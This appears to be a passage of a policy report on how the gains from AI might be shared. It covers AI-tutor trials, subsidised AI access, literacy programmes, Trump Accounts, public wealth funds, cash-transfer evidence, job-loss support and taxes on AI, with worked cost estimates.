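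In the third trial, at the University of Maryland, students with access to an AI tutor did worse. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to take an average student down to about the 36th percentile. It also lowered activity on the university's learning website by 0.90 standard deviations. Students seem to have used the tutor in place of other work that would have taught them more. First-generation students, whose parents didn't graduate from university, lost more than others.

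With only 30 instructors, a few unusual classes could have affected the Maryland result, and the effect across all courses (0.29) was only marginally significant. But earlier research points to the same danger. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students either ordinary GPT-4 or a version that gave hints when they practised maths. Both groups did much better than students without AI during practice. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the hint version did about as well as those who had never had it. Estonia's app follows the hint-based approach.

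Together, the trials suggest that AI tutors work better when they are part of lessons and make students do some of the work. However, the Sierra Leone result comes from Google's report on its own product, and teachers there may have improved the lessons in other ways. Students' gains were still unequal, even with teachers or hints.

### Paying for better tools

The case for subsidised access starts from the difference between free and paid AI. OpenAI argues in *AI for self empowerment* (2026) that AI becomes more useful with more computing power, and that every person, business and country therefore needs a share of it. Most people can already use OpenAI's free chatbot, which is funded by advertising, so a subsidy would mainly buy stronger models, longer use and agents. OpenAI would also be an obvious recipient of the money.

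At the usual $20 a month, a subscription for every American adult would cost about $65 billion a year, hundreds of times as much as all of AI-Ready America. A government could negotiate a much lower price, especially if it paid only for accounts that people used. Otherwise, much of the money would go to unused accounts or to people whose employers already pay. The cost and potential waste add to Ford and Ford's doubts about subsidies.

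In one experiment, free access to AI alone did little for the average Kenyan entrepreneur. In another, startups got more from their AI credits if they also learned where to use them. Neither experiment compared a free model with a paid one, so a stronger model might help people more than the one they had. That seems most likely for agents, which can finish work that a free chatbot only gives advice on.

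Narrower subsidies are easier to justify. A free month with a strong agent would cost a twelfth as much as a yearly subscription, and it could correct the outdated beliefs that Karpathy described. Paying for teachers' accounts spreads the benefit to students who would never buy one. In Estonia, 71 per cent of upper secondary teachers had activated their accounts by March 2026, up from 59 per cent in December. The share of teachers using AI tools rose by 20 percentage points over the year, but some of the new users would have started anyway. Apolitical also counts 3,523 weekly users among the 4,900 teachers in the scheme. That is slightly more than the 71 per cent who had activated accounts, so the figures must count different things, perhaps because some teachers used both ChatGPT and Gemini.

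Supplying two products, as Estonia does for teachers, makes it easier to drop one if it becomes expensive. Governments could also run open-weight models themselves. Or they could pay for access in public libraries, which would help people without a good internet connection at home.

In August 2026 NSF announced regional hubs that will give researchers, students and educators more access to the computers that AI needs. NSF plans to build them with state and local governments. The programme is worth $100 million and will begin with 10 hubs, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). If a leading AI chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the programme's budget would buy 2,500 chips, while the largest private data centres have hundreds of thousands. The hubs could still make a real difference to a small university. But people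 need technical skills to use such computers, so the hubs will narrow the gap between experts at rich and poor institutions and do little for the public.

### When a universal programme widens the gap

Whether a universal programme widens the gap depends on who takes it up. In Pew's survey, 41 per cent of lower-income Americans and 66 per cent of upper-income Americans used chatbots, so 59 per cent of the lower-income group and 34 per cent of the upper-income group could still start.

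| What the programme does | Lower-income users | Upper-income users | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 66% | 25 |
| A fifth of non-users in both groups start | 53% | 73% | 20 |
| A tenth of lower-income and a fifth of upper-income non-users start | 47% | 73% | 26 |

If the same proportion of non-users in each group starts using AI, the gap shrinks, because the lower-income group has more non-users. The gap grows only if upper-income non-users start at more than 1.7 times the rate of lower-income ones (59 divided by 34). The free courses from Harvard and MIT suggest this could easily happen when people have to sign up on their own.

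Programmes that mainly help existing users get better at AI, including most workplace training, are more likely to widen the gap, because more of the upper-income group already use AI. They may still be worth running for other reasons.

One remedy is to teach people about AI at school and at work, where they already have to be. Compulsory lessons reach pupils whatever their parents earn, and training in paid working hours reaches employees who wouldn't study in the evening. However, schools can't reach the older adults who use AI least, and American parents are unenthusiastic. In Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey for IBM, 40 per cent of parents wanted AI literacy as a required or optional subject, compared with 59 per cent of educators, and 28 per cent of parents thought AI didn't belong in schools at all.

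Another option is to offer the programme to everyone but spend more where people start further behind. In Estonia that could mean sending someone to the schools that couldn't set up accounts. 颜 and 胡 propose teaching farming uses of AI at village service centres, and teaching older people to recognise faked voices and faces. Older Chinese people show why courses should differ. Many of them know nothing about AI, yet 34.2 per cent of those over 60 strongly agreed that it was a good thing, compared with 19.9 per cent of the young. They probably need practice in spotting fraud more than encouragement to use AI.

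Course providers who are paid for each person enrolled have an incentive to enroll whoever is easiest to recruit. Paying them for improvement among people who start with low scores would reward teaching, but it requires short tests before and after the course that providers can't simply coach people to pass. 颜 and 胡 want China to monitor AI literacy regularly by region and group, which would at least show whether those furthest behind were catching up.

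A programme that widens the gap can still leave poorer people better off. If a course teaches everyone to recognise a scam, someone who learns a little is safer even if richer people learn more. But when people use the skills to compete for jobs, learning less than others can hurt their chances. If ten people apply for one job and the course improves the strongest applicants most, the others may be less likely to get it, even though they learned something useful.

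## Policies that share income and ownership

AI courses and cheaper subscriptions help only people who have a use for AI and who keep some of what they gain from it. Governments could instead share the gains directly by giving people assets or an income, regardless of what they know about AI. Proposals for doing this differ widely in who would pay.

### Investment accounts for children

In 2025, Congress created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts with tax advantages for American children under 18. The Treasury adds $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028 if a parent asks for it. Families, employers and charities can add more. The accounts can hold only index funds, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out.

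Parents originally had to sign their children up for Trump Accounts, and 7 million children got accounts that way, according to Gayed (2026), *The Treasury Just Opened 60 Million Investment Accounts in One Day*. On 1 October 2026 the Treasury announced that it had opened accounts for the other 60 million or so. But a parent still has to claim the account through an app before the family can manage it or add to it, according to *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026). The parent also has to request the $1,000 separately. By early December about 1.7 million children had received the $1,000, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026).

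Trump Accounts held over $9 billion on 1 December, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). About 27 million accounts held that money, an average of roughly $330 each, and some 40 million were empty. The government's $1,000 payments and gifts from family and friends together came to less than $3 billion. Most of the rest probably came from the computer maker Michael Dell and his wife Susan, who pledged $250 for each of 25 million children.

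If a child's $1,000 grows by 5 per cent a year after inflation, it is worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. If another child's parents also add $5,000 a year, the current limit on family contributions, that child has about $143,000. The account leaves the first child better off, but it could still widen the gap in wealth because families who can save gain much more from it.

Baby bonds, which the economists Darrick Hamilton and William Darity proposed in 2010, avoid this problem by giving poorer children more public money. Connecticut's version automatically invests $3,200 for each baby whose birth is covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. At the same 5 per cent, the money would grow to about $7,700 by the child's 18th birthday. Taxpayers bear the cost. The main objection is the delay, because a child born in 2026 gets nothing until 2044.

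Anthropic (2026) proposes extending Trump Accounts to young adults starting work and to workers whose jobs AI threatens, and eventually to all working-age adults. People could withdraw money to retrain or move house. The accounts could also receive shares in AI companies. Anthropic concedes that the accounts grow too slowly to make up for near-term job losses.

An index fund already holds some AI shares, but not many from any one company. If a company made up 3 per cent of the fund and its shares tripled, a $1,000 account would gain $60. Putting AI shares directly into the accounts would raise that gain, but it would expose children's savings to falls like the one in autumn 2026.

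### Alaska and Norway

A public wealth fund holds assets for all citizens and pays the returns to them or to the state. Alaska set one up in 1976 with part of its oil income and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $1,606 in 2019, according to *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). Norway's fund also comes from oil income, but it makes no direct payments to citizens. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund's value each year, mostly on public services. Texas and New Mexico mainly use their funds for education, according to Fortune (2026).

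Alaska's and Norway's funds have both lasted for decades, so a public fund can work. But Alaska's is vulnerable to politics. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half to help balance the state's budget. The benefits of Norway's fund are harder for voters to see because the money pays for hospitals and pensions.

Alaska and Norway started with oil that the public already owned, but a government that wants shares in AI companies has to buy them, take them as a tax or receive them as a gift. Buying them with borrowed money may achieve little, because if the government pays 4 per cent interest and the shares return 4 per cent, nothing is left to share out.

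### Proposals for a public stake in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. It would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in shares. Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI operations. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, estimates that the fund would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year to start with.

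The existing shareholders would pay. If a company with 100 shares issued another 100 to the fund, someone with 10 shares would own 5 per cent of it instead of 10 per cent. Most of the cost would fall on the rich, who own most shares, but pension savers would also lose.

Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public has a claim on AI as it does on oil. The argument is reasonable, but it also applies to search engines and textbooks, and it gives no reason why the share should be half.

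The fund would also have votes, which a seven-member commission, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use to block decisions it thought harmful, such as ones that would cause mass job losses. In Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders said that the public needs to be able to "stand up and say no". Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises the main objection, that this would give seven people too much power. A president could also try to fill the commission with allies.

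AI companies have made milder proposals. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests, among other ideas, a fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. The Decoder reports that the fund would buy long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy, and quotes OpenAI's admission that the gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". OpenAI calls the ideas "early and exploratory", while Tech Policy Press called the paper "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals".

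In July 2026 the Financial Times reported an idea from OpenAI's Sam Altman that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their shares to an American public fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). President Trump told TIME in September that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as it did with the chip maker Intel, but Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing one (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). As of June, no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans such shares (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

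Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies offering shares to the government want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owns shares in a company loses money if regulation lowers the company's value. If a safety rule cut the value of a $1.75 trillion company by a tenth, a public fund with a 10 per cent stake would lose $17.5 billion. Norway limits this problem by investing its fund abroad, mostly in small stakes in thousands of companies.

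### How large a fund would have to be

The yearly payment from a fund depends on its value, the share of that value it pays out, and the number of people:

payment per person = fund value × payout rate / number of people

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market. A fund with 10 per cent of the company would hold $175 billion. If it paid out 4 per cent a year, about 270 million American adults would share $7 billion, or $26 each. Paying them $1,000 each would take $270 billion a year, which would require a fund of $6.75 trillion at the same payout rate.

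| Fund | Value | Yearly payment per adult at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of a $1.75 trillion company | $87.5 billion | $13 |
| 10% of the company | $175 billion | $26 |
| 50% of the company | $875 billion | $130 |
| A fund the size of Norway's | $2 trillion | $296 |
| The fund needed for $1,000 each | $6.75 trillion | $1,000 |

The fund would need $25,000 for every adult. Norway's fund holds more than $350,000 for each citizen, which is possible because the country has a lot of oil and fewer than 6 million people.

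A $6.75 trillion fund made up of 10 per cent stakes would need companies worth $67.5 trillion in total, roughly the value of all the shares American households own, including those in funds and pensions. A fund could also start small and grow. If the $175 billion stake gained 10 per cent a year on top of its payouts, it would reach $6.75 trillion in about 38 years, or in 20 years at 20 per cent. Inflation would make $1,000 worth less by then.

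Sanders proposes reaching about $1,000 a person sooner by taking half of every large AI company. His arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. But the fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Sanders acknowledged to Roll Call that many AI companies don't make a profit yet. Large American companies pay dividends averaging a little over 1 per cent of their value. At 1 per cent, the fund would pay about $200 a person.

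Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The fund wouldn't have paid for its shares, so it couldn't lose money on them. But payments would still shrink, which would hurt people who had come to rely on them.

### Shares for workers and citizens

Companies could also give shares to their own workers. Anthropic lists such schemes among the measures that might become necessary if unemployment rose above its historical peaks. Staff at AI developers already get shares, but most people work for companies that only use AI. If a call centre gave its staff shares, they would gain something when AI cut its costs, at the expense of the other owners. But their savings and jobs would depend on the same company, so they could lose both at once. Workers who lost their jobs to AI before their shares vested would get nothing.

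Governments could give every citizen shares that they could sell when they wanted, instead of holding the shares in a fund. Russia did something similar in 1992, when it gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed money or didn't know what the vouchers were worth, and a few buyers built up large stakes. Knowledge of investing matters much more when people can sell, which is a good reason to put the shares in a fund or restrict sales.

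A British variant is still only a proposal. Emma Rockall, one of the economists behind the IMF model of AI and wealth, and two colleagues suggested an "AI Bond" that would pay for investment in AI and spread the returns across the country, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025).

### Cash payments

Cash helps people immediately, and its effects are better documented than those of most other proposals. In the largest American trial of guaranteed income, two charities gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The recipients were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas and Illinois, and had an average household income of about $29,900 before the trial. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic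 income study*.

Vivalt and colleagues found that people who got $1,000 a month worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their partners' hours fell by about as much. Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure, and they didn't find better jobs. They said they were more interested in starting a business but weren't measurably more likely to start one. Their well-being improved in the first year, then returned to the comparison group's level.

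For each extra dollar of payment, a household's other income fell by about 28 cents. Households on $1,000 a month received $11,400 a year more in payments than the other group, so they ended up roughly $8,200 a year better off. They spent nearly all of it, mainly on everyday goods and services.

The think tank CBPP interprets the results more favourably. According to its *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, people in their 20s replaced most of the lost working time with education, and the payments had no detectable effect on employment among those aged 30 to 40. Across all ages, however, Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on whether people earned degrees. The payments may also have had other benefits. OpenResearch, the non-profit that ran the study, reports that parents on $1,000 a month spent more on their children and said they supervised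 them more closely.

A fall in work is a problem when employers need workers, but it matters less if AI has left too few jobs, which is when most AI executives would want such payments. The trial also can't show how people would behave if the money were permanent, if everyone got it, or if their taxes rose to fund it. Alaska's dividend is permanent and nearly universal, but far smaller than the trial's payments. A study by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend didn't reduce employment overall, though more people worked part-time.

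Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggests that if AI permanently reduced the need for workers, taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The objection is cost, since paying every American adult $1,000 a month would take about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national income. A public wealth fund that paid out 4 per cent a year would need $81 trillion to cover it.

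### Support for people who lose their jobs

Targeted support costs much less than paying everyone. Wage insurance, for example, pays part of the difference when someone who loses a job takes a worse-paid one. If a worker's pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 and the insurance covers half the loss, she gets $7,500 a year for a limited time. Governments usually fund it, hoping people will go back to work sooner. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance gets more people into work and pays for itself by reducing spending on unemployment benefits and raising tax revenue. Studies in Canada and Germany had less encouraging results. Wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find any job.

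If unemployment reached about 10 per cent, Anthropic would make longer unemployment benefits its priority. It wants extensions to start automatically, because Congress has often had to pass emergency laws to extend them. During the financial crisis and the pandemic, longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. But many states use old computer systems, which took months to handle the pandemic extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Anthropic also proposes monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out and for new workers who can't find a first job.

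Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning propose a programme specifically for people who lose jobs to automation. It would start at about $700 million a year. According to Anthropic, the government spent as much on similar help for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. That budget would provide $10,000 each for 70,000 people, but only $700 each for a million. Officials would have to decide whose job AI had taken. A company might cut staff because of AI, weak sales and high interest rates, so one worker could qualify while another who needed the same help did not.

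Some measures could do harm if job losses turned out to be permanent. Anthropic notes that support tied to work could entrench the link between employment and income just when governments needed to loosen it. Wage insurance suits workers who can find another job within a year, but it would not suit a country that had lost half its jobs.

### Taxes on capital and AI

Governments tax wages more heavily than capital income, so a falling labour share would reduce tax revenue as a share of national income. Suppose the country in the earlier example, whose income grew by a tenth while its labour share fell from 60 to 55 per cent, taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15. Its tax revenue rises only from 24 to 25.6, so the government collects about 23 per cent of national income instead of 24.

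Raising capital gains tax would collect more from Americans whose assets have risen in value, but only when they sell. Their heirs generally pay nothing on gains made before the owner's death, so a founder who keeps his shares for life can avoid the tax entirely. According to Anthropic, the tax expert David Gamage proposes adding a low yearly tax on the wealth of businesses, so that companies that hide their profits would still pay something. This would require valuing businesses every year, which is difficult when an AI company's value can change by a third in a fortnight.

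The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose studying taxes on AI, starting with the tokens that companies sell to users. Token taxes would make sense while people still buy most of what the economy produces. If AI systems later consumed much of that output, Korinek and Lockwood think taxing computers and other hardware might be more effective, although it would discourage investment.

A token tax is easy to collect from a few large companies, but they could pass it on to customers. A 10 per cent tax would then add $2 a month to a $20 subscription, whether the subscriber was a cashier or a banker. People who ran open-weight models on their own computers would pay nothing. The tax might also raise little. If AI companies took in $100 billion a year, a 10 per cent tax would raise $10 billion, or $37 for each American adult.

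The other option is to tax what people buy. Of the 38 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only the United States has no national value-added tax. Such a tax would still bring in money if wages fell, but it takes a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they earn. A government could offset this by returning some of the revenue to them.

### Founders' pledges

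Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, Fortune reported in October 2026. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, every 1 per cent of Anthropic that they hold is worth $17.5 billion, of which they would give away $14 billion. Shared equally among American adults, that $14 billion would be a single payment of about $52 each. If it were invested instead, with 4 per cent paid out annually, each adult would receive about $2 a year.

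The founders don't have to share the $14 billion equally, though, and it could do far more for the people who need it most. The objection is that the donors decide who benefits and when, while voters decide how governments spend taxes. The founders can also give shares away and still control most shareholder votes. Pledges like this are usually moral commitments that courts can't enforce, and they would be worth less if the share price fell.

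Companies can also give money. In June 2026, Anthropic committed $200 million to research on policies for sharing AI's gains and $150 million to fellowships for people early in their careers. The combined $350 million could pay for large trials like the one on cash, but it is only about $1.30 per U.S. adult.

### What recipients have to know

None of these schemes requires people to understand AI, but some require them to know that the scheme exists and how to claim.

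| Scheme | What people have to do |
|---|---|
| Norway's fund | Nothing |
| Alaska's dividend | Apply every year |
| Trump Accounts | A parent claims the account and requests the $1,000 |
| Connecticut's baby bonds | Nothing at birth, but claim as an adult |
| Wage insurance | Find a new job and apply |

A Maine scheme that gave newborns money for college enrolled about 40 per cent of them when parents had to opt in. In an Oklahoma experiment that began in 2007, researchers automatically opened accounts for randomly chosen babies. Nearly all of those babies had an account, compared with a few per cent of babies whose parents had to open one.

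Automatic enrolment opened the Trump Accounts, but most eligible children still don't have the $1,000. In a September 2026 survey by Commonwealth, a non-profit, 65 per cent of parents with eligible children had heard of the accounts, according to EconoTimes, but only a quarter of eligible children had received the money by December. Information alone probably won't close the gap, because parents also have to use the app and make the extra request. The Treasury could remove both steps for the $1,000, since it already knows who the children are.

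Once the money arrives, recipients need little knowledge of investing. An index fund spreads a Trump Account across many companies, even if the parents know nothing about index funds. Lusardi and colleagues attributed a large part of wealth inequality to differences in financial knowledge. A scheme that invests for everyone in the same way removes the effect of those differences on the money it covers.

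### What the public supports

Americans seem interested in the accounts but unsure about them. In Commonwealth's survey, 5 per cent of eligible parents had opened one, 38 per cent intended to and 36 per cent were undecided. Automatic enrolment began only after the survey.

Support for cash payments depends on their purpose. In a 2018 report by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48 per cent of Americans supported a basic income for people who lose jobs to AI. In a 2020 Pew poll, 45 per cent favoured paying all adults $1,000 a month, whether or not they work, and 54 per cent opposed it. Two-thirds of adults under 30 were in favour, while most people aged 65 or over were against. Both polls predate ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed as people became more worried about their jobs.

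In the Gallup survey, 80 per cent of those who supported a basic income thought companies that benefit from AI should pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46 per cent were willing to pay higher taxes themselves.
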